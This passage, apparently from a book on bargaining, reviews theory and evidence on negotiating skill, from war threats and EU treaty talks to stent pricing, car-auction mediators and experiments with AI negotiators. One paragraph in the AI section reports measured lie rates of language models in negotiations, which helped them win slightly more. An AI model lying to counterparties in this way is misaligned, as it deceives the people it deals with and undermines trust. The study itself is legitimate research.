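A country's resolve depends on how much it cares about the issue and how much a war would hurt it. Suppose B comes to value the land twice as much. The harm B would suffer from the same war now equals only 0.05 of the land's value to B, so the most it will let A have falls from 0.8 to 0.75. The least A will accept stays at 0.6. If B became stronger instead, and A's chance of winning fell by 0.05, both limits would fall by 0.05.

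A side's stake in the dispute matters more when war is costly. If war cost each side 0.3, doubling B's stake would lower B's limit by 0.15. This helps explain why a weaker country can sometimes hold out against a stronger one that cares less about the dispute.

Leaders seem to learn about each other's resolve more readily than about each other's strength. Fearon says they very commonly revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight, but he knows of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that they themselves were less likely to win. He suggests that disagreements about strength may arise more because complicated military situations are hard to judge than because of secret information. If so, an adviser could help just by asking why the other side is so confident.

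### Public threats

B may be more determined than A realizes, but B can't prove it with words alone. Fearon lists five common ways to make a threat more believable: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and creating a political penalty at home for backing down. Political scientists call that penalty an audience cost, and Schelling's union leader relies on the same kind.

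If B expects to win 0.3 of the land in a war that would cost it 0.15, it would normally let A have up to 0.85. Now B's president publicly promises never to give up more than 0.75, and breaking the promise would carry an audience cost equal to losing another 0.1 of the land. If A demands 0.8, the president gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by giving in and 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 by fighting. She fights, so A does better to demand 0.75. The promise has improved B's terms by 0.1, the full amount of the audience cost.

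The danger is that A's president may already have promised to get 0.8 and would face unacceptable consequences for breaking that promise. The two countries would then fight over a difference of 0.05. Fearon points out that a threat is informative only if a less determined leader would be afraid to make it. The most convincing threats therefore often create a real risk of war.

In survey experiments, people generally think less of a leader who threatens force and backs down than of one who stays out of the dispute, but it is much less clear that this disapproval has decided real crises. Historians who have looked for the effect in confrontations between great powers have found little sign of it, and leaders often word their threats vaguely enough that they can back down. A president who can blame new information or claim a partial victory may lose much less than 0.1 by retreating, and a rival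 who expects this will take her promise less seriously.

### Fighting for a reputation

A government may also fight because other countries are watching. If it concedes in one dispute, they may conclude that it is very reluctant to fight and demand more. Fearon notes that people sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. He uses the same reasoning to explain why Finland and the Chechens fought much larger opponents, since even a losing war can show that a people is hard to subjugate.

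In the last example, if B's president had made no public promise, B would lose 0.05 by fighting over a demand of 0.8, because it would get 0.15 from war instead of 0.2 from accepting. But if B expected similar disputes with two other neighbors, and each would demand 0.05 less after seeing it fight, B would gain 0.1 in those disputes, more than it lost by fighting. It would gain nothing this way if its neighbors already knew its true costs.

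Scholars disagree about how much rivals infer from a country's past behavior. Rivals can also judge a threat by what the country has at stake in the current dispute and what forces it has nearby. A leader who fights only to protect a reputation may therefore be fighting for something that hardly affects the next dispute.

### Do skilled go-betweens matter?

A mediator who hears each side's limit in confidence and tells A and B whether a deal is possible may not help much. If B has a reason to bluff to A, it has much the same reason to bluff to anybody A listens to.

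Moravcsik (1999), in *A New Statecraft?*, uses this argument against the view that skilled international officials often determine whether negotiations succeed. His evidence comes from the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The setting helps isolate the effect of persuasion, even though war wasn't the alternative there, because governments had to agree unanimously on major treaties and officials had no votes, money or troops to bargain with.

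Moravcsik asks why governments with millions of employees would need a handful of officials to supply them with ideas and information. He studied five sets of negotiations in which admirers say these officials played a decisive role.

| Negotiations | What the officials or their allies wanted | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Rome, 1950s | Jean Monnet preferred an atomic energy agency to a common market | Both, but the agency achieved little |
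| Farm policy, 1960s | Low prices and openness to imports | High prices and protection from imports |
| European Monetary System, 1970s | Large transfers to poorer countries | An exchange-rate system without them |
| Single European Act, 1980s | A broad plan to remove barriers to trade | Much of that plan |
| Maastricht Treaty, 1991 | Looser terms for monetary union than Germany's | Mostly Germany's terms |

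Officials can do much of the work in a negotiation without much influence on the result. Jacques Delors, president of the Commission, the Community's executive, chaired the committee that drew up the plan for monetary union, and he did much of the drafting. But when Moravcsik interviewed committee members, including Delors, none could recall a significant proposal that Delors had made or blocked. Even the most admired officials did not succeed consistently. Walter Hallstein, an earlier Commission president, seemed highly effective until 1965, when he overruled better-informed colleagues and challenged Charles de Gaulle over farm finance. Hallstein lost after France boycotted the Community for six months.

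The Single European Act was the exception. The plan behind it combined nearly 300 measures on matters such as customs forms, food rules and industrial standards. No national ministry was responsible for all of them, and the multinational firms that stood to gain were poorly organized. Officials in Brussels had contacts across these fields and could put the package together. Moravcsik concludes that the officials made the agreement more efficient but finds no sign that they changed how countries divided the gains.

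Moravcsik's case depends on the claim that the other four negotiations left no important gains unrealized. He admits that successful agreements tend to look efficient in retrospect, so he checked whether participants complained, whether later commentators identified missed opportunities, and whether governments had plenty of proposals to choose from. These checks are reasonable, but laboratory negotiators often miss joint gains without realizing it, so a lack of complaints doesn't prove that the participants found every gain.

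Oran Young, a specialist in international cooperation, objected that Moravcsik had overlooked what leaders do when threats and commitments leave the parties stuck. He pointed to arms control and trade talks that dragged on for years, and to troubled negotiations over climate change and the law of the sea. Moravcsik (1999), in *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation*, replies that such talks are usually slow because governments face opposition at home or don't much want a deal. Nuclear arms talks moved slowly for years, then finished quickly once Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet aims. That change should not have made so much difference if unskilled negotiators had been the main obstacle.

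### The power of the chair

The case for leadership is stronger when the leader has some control over procedure. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, points out that whoever chairs a negotiation can usually decide the order of business, who speaks and how to summarize the results. With many countries and issues, somebody has to do this or the talks may never reach a workable agenda. Chairs also have better information than the other parties, and Tallberg expects them to use both advantages to benefit themselves as well as the group.

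Tallberg argues that a chair can help governments reach a deal they would otherwise miss because they are hiding what they want, and can also tilt that deal towards its own interests. He tests this on talks chaired by Germany and on the 2000 talks, chaired by France, that led to the Treaty of Nice. His claim goes further than Moravcsik's finding that outside officials had no effect on how the gains were divided.

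There is also evidence that drafting influences outcomes. Stubb concludes in *Flexible integration and the Amsterdam Treaty* that civil servants had the most influence on the treaty negotiations of 1996 and 1997. Some worked for the countries that took turns chairing the talks, and others for the Council Secretariat, which serves the governments' meetings. *European Union Intergovernmental Conferences*, a statistical study of the same negotiations, also finds that administrative leadership significantly shaped the outcome.

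The Secretariat could help partly because governments trusted it. They often tested their positions on it, which suggests a go-between can learn things that governments hide from each other. At the Nice summit in 2000, it supplied wording on trade policy that France, Denmark and Greece could accept. But it had less influence on the Nice negotiations overall than on the Amsterdam Treaty. It tends to matter most on technical questions and when the country chairing the talks supports it.

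These findings conflict less with Moravcsik's than they seem to. He agrees that somebody has to draft texts and broker compromises, and he credits the countries in the chair with doing much of this at Maastricht, but he argues that governments can usually find someone to do it. Much of a chair's power also comes with the job rather than from negotiating skill in the strict sense. Because the chair controls the agenda, a mediocre negotiator in that position may achieve more than a gifted one without it.

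*Bargaining Power in the European Council* (Tallberg 2007) compares skill and power most directly. It draws on 33 interviews with heads of government, foreign ministers and senior officials about bargaining at European summits. The interviewees described member states' economic strength, population and other resources as the most important source of influence, and the reason France, Germany and Britain usually did best. Vetoes, control of the chair and leaders' personal qualities also mattered, but less.

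Politicians have reasons to exaggerate their own importance, so Tallberg asked about general patterns instead of particular triumphs. If vanity still affected the answers, it probably made personal qualities seem more important than they were. Those qualities weren't all skill, since they included a leader's standing at home. A prime minister who has just won an election can make promises that an equally clever one about to lose office cannot.

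## How much better do skilled negotiators do?

It is hard to separate a leader's negotiating skill from the strength of their country's position, because we can't have the leaders of France and Denmark, for example, swap countries. It is easier to run experiments in which students negotiate from the same position with one partner after another. If a student does well each time, skill is a more likely explanation than luck or a weak opponent.

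In *Are Some Negotiators Better Than Others?* (2008), Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues had each person bargain with several partners in turn. The exercise allowed for joint gains as well as conflict. Stable differences between people accounted for 46 percent of the variation in results.

A good negotiator might do well against some people and badly against others. It is hard to tell whether a bad result came from the pairing or a bad day, because if the same two people bargain again, they remember the first time. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues avoided this problem by using twins in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects* (2018). While one twin bargained with a series of partners, the other bargained separately with those partners' twins. If Ann does unusually well against Bob, and her twin does unusually well against his,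 the pairing probably contributed to the result.

The pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than the individuals' own characteristics did. But individual characteristics explained more than twice as much as the pairing of the variation in how people felt about the negotiation. Twins aren't perfect copies of each other, so the method probably misses some of both effects. The exercise also involved only dividing something, which may be why individuals mattered less than in the 2008 experiment. Still, a firm's best negotiator may not be the right person to send to every meeting.

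### Does intelligence help?

In *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (1998), Barry and Friedman looked for the traits that make someone good at dividing a fixed sum. They paired 368 graduate management students to negotiate the unit price of an industrial product. Every seller had a minimum price of $10 and every buyer a maximum of $35, so nobody had a better alternative than anyone else in the same role.

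The average price was about $22, close to the midpoint, but prices varied a lot. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from the average, was $5.62, or 22 percent of the $25 range. With that much variation, something other than the alternatives clearly affected the price.

Intelligence had little to do with how much students gained. The correlation between their gains and their scores on the GMAT, the business-school entrance exam, was 0.09 for buyers and 0.02 for sellers. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in gains. But these students had all got into the same kind of graduate program, so the experiment doesn't show how a much less intelligent negotiator would do. They also had little to analyze, because they had their limits in writing and only one number to discuss.

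Extraversion mattered more, and it was a handicap. A buyer who was one standard deviation more extraverted than average paid roughly $1.46 more, about 6 percent of the range. In 34 pairs, one side was clearly extraverted and the other clearly wasn't. The average price in these pairs was $18.01 when the seller was the extravert and $23.07 when the buyer was.

Extraverts seem to have lost this money in the opening offers. A first offer can act as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgments towards it, and extraverts made counteroffers closer to the first offer they received. Once Barry and Friedman adjusted for the opening offers, extraversion no longer predicted the result. Agreeable people were also more easily anchored, and agreeable sellers lost more money after the opening offers.

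The results differed when students had to work out what to trade. In a second exercise, 49 pairs negotiated how freely a store could use or sublet its space in a new shopping mall. Two doctoral students rated the agreements. The correlation between a pair's combined GMAT score and the combined value of its deal was 0.40. Pairs with two high scorers did best, but one high scorer also seemed to help.

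The cleverer person didn't necessarily benefit. The mall developer's score had a correlation of 0.50 with the deal's value to the store, but a weak negative correlation with its value to the developer. Perhaps clever developers solved the store's problems without charging enough for the solutions. The sample was small, though, and the raters scored the agreements relative to one another, so their scores can't be converted into money.

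### High targets and first offers

In the pricing exercise, students who aimed higher did much better. The correlation between a student's target price and gain was about 0.6 in both roles. First offers, measured from each student's own limit, also predicted gains, with correlations of 0.65 for buyers and 0.38 for sellers.

These correlations probably overstate what a high target or a bold first offer can achieve. The students reported their targets after the negotiation, when they knew the result. People who open boldly may also be tougher later. An extreme offer can also make its sender look foolish or persuade the other side to leave. But only four pairs in this exercise failed to agree, partly because the range was so wide, so students took little risk by asking for a lot.

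*Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All* reports that buyers with weak alternatives make worse first offers when they are anxious. In an experiment for *Precious Property or Magnificent Money?*, people bartering moved less towards the opponent's first offer than people negotiating a price.

There is better evidence that setting a target can help, because some researchers have assigned targets at random. *Using Self-regulation to Successfully Overcome the Negotiation Disadvantage of Low Power* reports an experiment with 63 pairs, each made up of a strong and a weak negotiator. Without special instructions, the weak side trailed by an average of 8.2 points. It came out 1.2 points ahead when the researchers gave it a goal and 4.4 points ahead when they gave it a plan, though neither lead was statistically distinguishable from a tie. The effect of about 1.2 standard deviations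 is very large, and results this large from about 20 pairs per group often shrink when somebody repeats the experiment.

Training can also help. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, players who had learned backward induction kept about 43 cents more of a $5 pie, or nearly 9 percent of it, when they faced untrained opponents. But that was a short game with a known solution, and few business negotiations have one.

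### Are some people simply better at it?

Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, combined the results of many studies and found that intelligence, emotional intelligence and numerous personality traits predicted how well people negotiated. Conscientiousness was the only one of the five main personality traits that predicted nothing. Researchers had long thought that personal traits hardly mattered in negotiation, a belief that Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein trace to an early review based on limited data.

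Traits had stronger effects in field data than in the laboratory. This could be because preparation and persistence matter more in real negotiations than in a short exercise. But in the field, able people may also work for stronger firms or receive better offers elsewhere, and some of that advantage could be mistaken for skill.

Even after this meta-analysis, *Individual differences in negotiation* (Elfenbein, 2021) called the evidence for individual differences "relatively weak". Researchers may have been measuring the wrong traits. The 2008 experiment found large differences between people without having to identify the causes. Another review, also called *Individual Differences in Negotiation*, reports that the most reliable predictors of success are positive expectations and feeling comfortable with negotiating. People can change both more easily than their intelligence, though some may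 feel confident because they are already good at negotiating.

### What hospitals pay for the same stent

Chester Karrass advertised his company's negotiation seminars in airline magazines with the line "you don't get what you deserve, you get what you negotiate". Grennan (2014), in *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage*, tested this claim using coronary stents, the small metal tubes that hold open blocked heart arteries. American hospitals negotiate separately with each manufacturer and often pay quite different prices for the same stent.

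The data cover the monthly price and quantity of each stent at 96 hospitals from January 2004 to June 2007. Insurers generally paid a hospital the same amount whichever stent it used, so in the short run the hospital kept whatever it saved on stents.

A hospital might pay more because its doctors strongly prefer a particular stent. It might also simply have struck a bad deal. To separate these explanations, Grennan used the weighted Nash formula, with the manufacturer's share of the surplus as its bargaining weight:

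price = manufacturer's cost + manufacturer's share × added value

Added value is what the hospital and manufacturer gain together from a contract for that stent, given the other stents the hospital can use. The data contain only the price, so Grennan had to estimate the rest:

1. When the price of a stent changed at a hospital, some doctors switched to other stents or treatments and others didn't. Their choices indicate how much the hospital would lose by doing without it.
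2. If manufacturers get a third of the added value, the price should rise by about 33 cents for every extra dollar of it. The part of the price that doesn't rise with added value is the cost.
3. With a cost and an added value for each stent, only one share fits the price that each hospital paid.

For one of the newer, drug-coated stents, the average price in September 2005 was $2,508. The estimated cost was $1,103 and the average added value was $4,298, so the manufacturer got about a third of the surplus. In principle, the two sides could have agreed on almost any price from about $1,100 to $5,400.

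Grennan then compared how much the manufacturer's share and the added value varied from hospital to hospital. Variation in the share accounted for 79 percent of the total on average, ranging from 72 to 93 percent for individual stents. He calls whatever determines the share "bargaining ability".

### A large share of a small difference

The 79 percent is the share of the differences in stent prices between hospitals that bargaining ability explains, not a share of the price itself. If every hospital paid between $2,500 and $2,510, bargaining ability might still explain 79 percent of the differences, but a better negotiator would save a hospital at most about $10 per stent.

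Grennan (2011), in *Price Discrimination and Bargaining*, reports an interquartile range of $310 in the prices hospitals pay for the drug-coated stent. This is the gap between a hospital that pays more than three quarters of the others do and one that pays more than only a quarter of them do. It is about 12 percent of the average price and 7 percent of the surplus, and comes to around $300,000 a year for a typical hospital.

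Suppose two hospitals pay $2,350 and $2,660 for a stent whose added value is $4,298 at both. The manufacturer gets 29 percent of the surplus at the first hospital and 36 percent at the second. This difference in bargaining weight is much smaller than the one between 0.5 and 0.75 in the machine examples.

Not all of the $310 reflects lasting ability, either. Grennan traced 29 percent of the variation in bargaining ability to individual hospitals and manufacturers, 36 percent to particular pairs of them, and 35 percent to changes over time within a pair. As in the experiment with twins, the pairing mattered more than the individual parties. The manufacturers' bargaining abilities were hard to tell apart, so most of the 29 percent comes from hospitals that consistently did well or badly.

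If we count only what follows a hospital from one supplier to the next, that is 29 percent of 79 percent, or 23 percent of the variation. Variation here means variance, which is in squared units, so we have to take a square root to get back to dollars. The result is a gap of about $150 between the same two positions in the ranking, or 6 percent of the price and a little over 3 percent of the surplus. (This is only a rough guide, because the percentages come from different parts of the data.)

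### What else is in bargaining ability?

Grennan acknowledges that bargaining ability could be partly "a measure of our ignorance", since it includes every price difference that the rest of the model doesn't explain. A hospital may do well for reasons that aren't strictly skill, such as being able to wait, belonging to a chain that negotiates for all its members, or having administrators who care more about price than its doctors do.

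A hospital's ability to move its business elsewhere may also partly explain the terms it gets. Hospitals got better terms from a manufacturer on older, bare-metal stents when they bought a larger share of their stents from it. This discount did not clearly appear for drug-coated stents, where doctors may have stronger preferences. A buyer who can offer a supplier more business, or take it away, is in a better position even with a mediocre negotiator.

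Errors in the model could also look like bargaining ability. If the model overestimates a stent's value to a hospital, it will underestimate the manufacturer's share by the same proportion. Manufacturers' shares did tend to be low at hospitals where added value was high. The hospitals with the most to gain may bargain best, but estimation errors would produce the same pattern.

But error is unlikely to explain everything. Some hospitals got good terms from several manufacturers, and hospitals' terms improved over the period. They improved fastest for the hospitals that had been doing worst, at about 11 percent a year near the bottom of the ranking and 4 percent near the top. Grennan suggests that hospitals were learning.

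### Skill or a price list?

If hospitals were learning, some may have been learning what other hospitals paid. In *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, Grennan and Swanson (2019) studied hospitals that subscribed to a database of other hospitals' purchases. A hospital that logged in could see how much it would have saved by paying the average or lowest price. The main analysis covers 508 facilities that bought stents between 2009 and 2014.

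Hospitals joined at different times, so Grennan and Swanson could compare how prices changed at hospitals with and without access. The average effect was small and uncertain. But when a hospital had been paying a high price for a stent, access lowered that price by $27, or by $71 if the hospital also bought the stent in large quantities. The average stent cost $1,615 by then, so the savings were about 2 and 4 percent.

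The database could have lowered prices in two ways. Hospitals might have learned from it how low the supplier would go, or managers might have used it to see which purchasing agents were doing badly, so the agents tried harder. New brands of stent helped separate these explanations. When a brand came out, the database held no prices for it, but agents knew that their managers could compare prices later. Fear of doing badly in that comparison should therefore have lowered prices immediately, while information about the supplier could help only once other hospitals' prices appeared. The evidence mostly supported the information explanation.

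Part of what looks like poor bargaining is therefore ignorance of what the supplier will accept. Knowing this counts as skill by the definition used here, but the negotiator needs no special talent to learn it, because the hospital can buy the information.

It's harder to say how much of the price difference between hospitals is due to information. Before hospitals had access to this information, the standard deviation of stent prices was $164. If prices followed a bell curve, the most expensive fifth would have averaged about $230 above the mean, so a saving of $71 would close less than a third of that gap. However, many contracts weren't up for renegotiation, so the effect on newly negotiated prices must have been larger. Skill and unmeasured differences in bargaining position may each explain part of the rest.

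### Does practice help?

Matthew Backus and colleagues (2020) studied haggling across more than 25 million eBay listings in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement. Negotiators who showed signs of patience or experience tended to get better terms, as did those with better outside options.

Experience isn't the same as skill. Someone who has sold thousands of phones on eBay probably has more of them in stock and can lose one buyer without much harm.

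Comparing professionals with amateurs raises the same problem. Used-car dealers get higher prices than private sellers, and *Intermediaries in Decentralized Markets* attributes this partly to greater bargaining power. But the dealers also picked better cars and were better at matching cars with buyers, so the price difference alone could make their salesmanship seem more important than it was.

### The people who carry the offers

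Skill may make more difference to whether people agree than to the price they agree on. When the high bid at a wholesale car auction is too low, an auction house employee mediates by phone between the seller and the high bidder. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2021) compared 119 of these mediators across 78,950 negotiations.

A mediator a quarter of the way up the ranking closed 41 percent of negotiations, and one three quarters of the way up closed 75 percent. They differed partly because better mediators tended to get easier cases. After adjusting for the car, the bids, the buyer and the seller, Larsen and colleagues found a gap of 22 percentage points. When they randomly shuffled the results among mediators, the gap was only about 6 points, so luck can't explain most of the 22-point gap.

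The mediators had no detectable effect on the price. Their employer mainly wanted as many sales as possible, so they had little reason to favor either side. The best ones also didn't succeed by keeping people talking, as this comparison of the weakest, middle and strongest thirds shows:

| | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller accepts the bid at once | 34% | 51% | 67% |
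| Talks continue if the seller doesn't | 64% | 59% | 40% |
| Deal in the end | 47% | 59% | 70% |

If the weakest third of negotiators had been as good as the strongest at getting the seller to accept on the first call, with nothing else changed, they would have closed about 73 percent of their negotiations. A seller who accepts immediately may not be giving up much, since the final price averaged only 2 percent above the high bid.

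In *Mediation in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2020), an earlier version of the study, one mediator described a trick for getting agreement later in the talks. A seller was willing to take $3,200 for a car. The mediator told the buyer that the seller wanted $3,600, and the buyer refused to pay more than $3,200. After pretending to check, the mediator told each of them that the other had accepted their price. Both could feel they had set the terms, though the method works only if neither finds out.

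Mediators who had worked at the auction house longer also closed deals at a higher rate. Doubling a mediator's time in the job was associated with an increase of about 6 percentage points in that rate. Mediators may have improved with practice, or the weaker ones may have left.

Raising the chance of a sale by 22 percentage points can be worth more than a lot of hard bargaining over the price. Suppose the machine's owner would gain 20 from a sale, and a better mediator raises the chance of one from 48 to 70 percent. Her expected gain rises from 9.6 to 14. To do as well with the weaker mediator, she would have to gain about 29 from each sale, raising her share of the surplus from 50 to 73 percent. This example slightly overstates the benefit, because the extra deals are probably less valuable than the ones that would have happened anyway. But Larsen and colleagues find that the better mediators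 did increase the total gains from trade, not just the number of sales.

### How much does skill move the price?

The best evidence on dividing a surplus comes from the pricing exercise, the bargaining lessons and the stents. To put them on a similar scale, we can compare a negotiator ranked at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th. For the lessons, we compare trained players with untrained ones.

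Suppose that half of the variation in price in the pricing exercise came from lasting differences in ability, split equally between buyers and sellers. One standard deviation of ability would then be worth about $2.80 a unit, and the gap between the two negotiators would be about $3.80. Half is close to the 46 percent in the 2008 experiment, but it is probably too high for a negotiation over a single price, given the results of the experiment with twins.

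| Evidence | Share of surplus | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing exercise, if half the variation is ability | 15% | 17% |
| Pricing exercise, buyer's extraversion alone | 8% | 9% |
| Lessons in backward induction | 9% | no price |
| Stents, whole difference between hospitals | 7% | 12% |
| Stents, the part that follows a hospital | 3% | 6% |

Skill at dividing the surplus is therefore plausibly worth 3 to 15 percent of it, and I would guess 5 to 10 percent in most negotiations. The stent figures could be too high, since they include differences in bargaining position. The very best negotiators are too rare to affect a comparison between quartiles, so we can't learn much about them from these figures.

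How much a given share of the surplus changes the price depends on how wide the bargaining range is. Stents and the product in the pricing exercise both had a surplus larger than the average price, so a small change in the split moved the price a lot. The surplus on the machine is only half of its usual price of $80,000, so 3 to 15 percent of the surplus is $1,200 to $6,000, or 1.5 to 7.5 percent of the price.

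## What happens when an AI negotiates, and when it only advises?

Unlike a person, a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) can start each negotiation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can put several models in the same position thousands of times.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models and 15,000 price negotiations. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 products. Each side had a secret reservation price, the seller named the first price, and the two had up to ten rounds to agree. For 400 of the products, there was a price both sides could accept. The table shows each model's average share of the surplus in the deals it made on those 400 products.

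| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 35% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 24% | 58% |

The best buyer took 23 percentage points more of the surplus than the weakest buyer, and the best seller took 27 points more than the weakest seller. On the machine, with its $40,000 surplus, those gaps would be worth about $9,000 and $11,000.

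Among people, skill seems to be worth 3 to 15 percent of the surplus, based on comparing negotiators at the 75th and 25th percentiles. With five models, the closest equivalent is the gap between the second best and the second worst, which is 11 points for buyers and 15 for sellers, near the top of the human range. The gaps between the best and worst models look much larger, but they aren't comparable to that range.

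The best model, o3, did well mainly by asking for a lot and then making large concessions. As a seller, it opened at three times its own reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it closed 96 percent of possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, giving up about two thirds of its remaining gain with each new offer, but it closed only 86 percent of possible deals, the lowest share of any buyer.

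For the other 200 products, no price suited both sides, and the right result was no deal. As the buyer, o3 still got GPT-4.1 to sell below its own limit in 11.5 percent of these negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. Stronger opponents mostly kept to their limits. The ZOPA therefore caps what a skilled negotiator can gain only if the other side sticks to its limit.

### Buying and selling for real people

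The products in those negotiations existed only as descriptions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let its model Claude trade their actual belongings. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two of them, each employee had a 50 percent chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model.

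Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences were 13 and 12 percent of the average price of $20.05, about as large as the gap in what hospitals pay for the same stent. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku.

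The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice the disadvantage, and they rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The trial was small and the volunteers all worked for the company, but the random assignment makes it fairly good evidence that the model caused the price differences.

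A model that beats other models might still lose to a trained person. *PieArena*, a study by Zhu and colleagues, had OpenAI's GPT-5 negotiate with students finishing a business-school negotiation course. In 68 sessions over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60 percent of the surplus. With that share, a buyer would pay about $76,000 for the machine instead of $80,000. However, GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the role may account for part of its advantage.

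The students took 54 percent of the surplus in a job negotiation with several issues. That lead is small enough to be chance, and they had just had coaching for this kind of exercise. GPT-5 may be better than students at finding joint gains. In a similar exercise, two copies of it reached 96 percent of the largest possible surplus, compared with 87 percent for pairs of students. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5, another leading model, reached only 80 percent.

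Some of the models' success may come from lying. Zhu and colleagues used other models to check the transcripts for lies and estimated lie rates of about 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 11 percent for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get more, but a typical difference in lying was associated with only about 2 more points of the surplus.

### Does the stronger model always get more?

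In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Only the buyer knew how much demand the product had. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both knew each side's discount factor. They used nine models from three companies, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, GPT-5.2 got 52 percent of the surplus as the buyer, while another copy of GPT-5-mini got 42 percent. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, GPT-5.2 got 38 percent as the buyer and GPT-5-mini got 35 percent.

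The pattern did not hold between models from different companies. Against Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max got 61 percent of the surplus as a buyer but only 21 percent as a seller, while GPT-5.2 got 43 percent as a buyer and 46 percent as a seller. A firm choosing between the two for this opponent would therefore want Qwen3-Max for buying and GPT-5.2 for selling. All three were their companies' best models, so these results aren't evidence that a clearly weaker model can beat a stronger one. But they do suggest that a single ranking by general ability is a poor guide to which model will get the better price.

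The discount factors mattered more than the choice of model. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 71 percent of the surplus on average if the buyer was much more patient, and 40 percent if the seller was. Theory predicted about 91 and 13 percent, so the buyer's share changed in the predicted direction, but only by about two-fifths as much as predicted. People in the Aberdeen experiments also responded less than theory predicts to a change in what they could fall back on.

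Liang and Xu calculate that patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in the split, and the models' capability for 8 percent. But all the factors in their calculation together explained only about 15 percent of the total variation. The rest came from chance and from factors they left out, such as which company made the model.

Some models don't use their bargaining position at all. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had models bargain with copies of themselves over a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. People in the same exercise typically settled at $230,000, while two of the four models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire $10,000 gain from the sale.

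The researchers then varied which side had a good alternative and plenty of time. Given details of the house and its neighborhood, GPT-4.1 nano typically settled at $235,000 whether the seller was strong, the seller was weak, or the buyer was strong. Another model, o4-mini, got the effect backwards, typically settling at about $226,000 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the seller was weak.

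A principal with such a delegate would gain little from finding a rival bidder. Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability "does not improve with better models", but they tested only small OpenAI models that are now old. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations, while the three best never did when bargaining with copies of themselves. *PieArena* found a similar improvement in arithmetic, with GPT-4.1 calculating correctly only 5 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 every time.

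The rankings are out of date, because even the newest models tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The gaps between leading models may also have narrowed, because part of o3's advantage came from opponents' mistakes that better models rarely make.

### The same model as adviser and delegate

In nearly all these experiments, the model was a delegate that could make and accept offers itself. An AI can also help in other ways. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes a framework by Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch with four positions for the AI, each giving it a different amount of authority. The AI can sit in front of its principal as an agent, beside the principal, behind the principal, or between the two sides.

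*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from *PieArena*, directly compared an AI adviser with an AI delegate. In the study, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player had colored chips and privately knew what each color was worth to them. Players took turns proposing trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two could accept or decline.

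Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it. In every game, players could choose on each turn whether to use the AI.

The researchers measured the share of the largest possible total gain that each group achieved. Groups without AI, from an earlier study, averaged 0.537. Access to an adviser raised the average by 0.006, access to a coach by 0.026 and access to a delegate by 0.084. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was not significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help at once (p = 0.10). Yet 44 percent of the players said they would choose the adviser if they played again, and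 only 19 percent said they would choose the delegate.

Zhu and colleagues think people diluted the advice. Players asked the adviser for help with 55 percent of their proposals. When they got a suggestion, they sent it unchanged about 71 percent of the time, and when they edited it, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. They took even less notice of the coach. Only about 30 percent changed their proposal after hearing its comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck to their first choice 96 percent of the time.

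But dilution can explain only a small part of the gap between adviser and delegate. Players sent the adviser's suggestion unedited for roughly 39 percent of their proposals (71 percent of 55 percent), not much less than the 49 percent for which they used the delegate.

| | Adviser games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|
| Trades proposed with AI help | 158 | 160 |
| Average joint gain from each | 3.20 | 3.29 |
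| Trades proposed without AI | 157 | 186 |
| Average joint gain from each | 2.68 | 3.11 |

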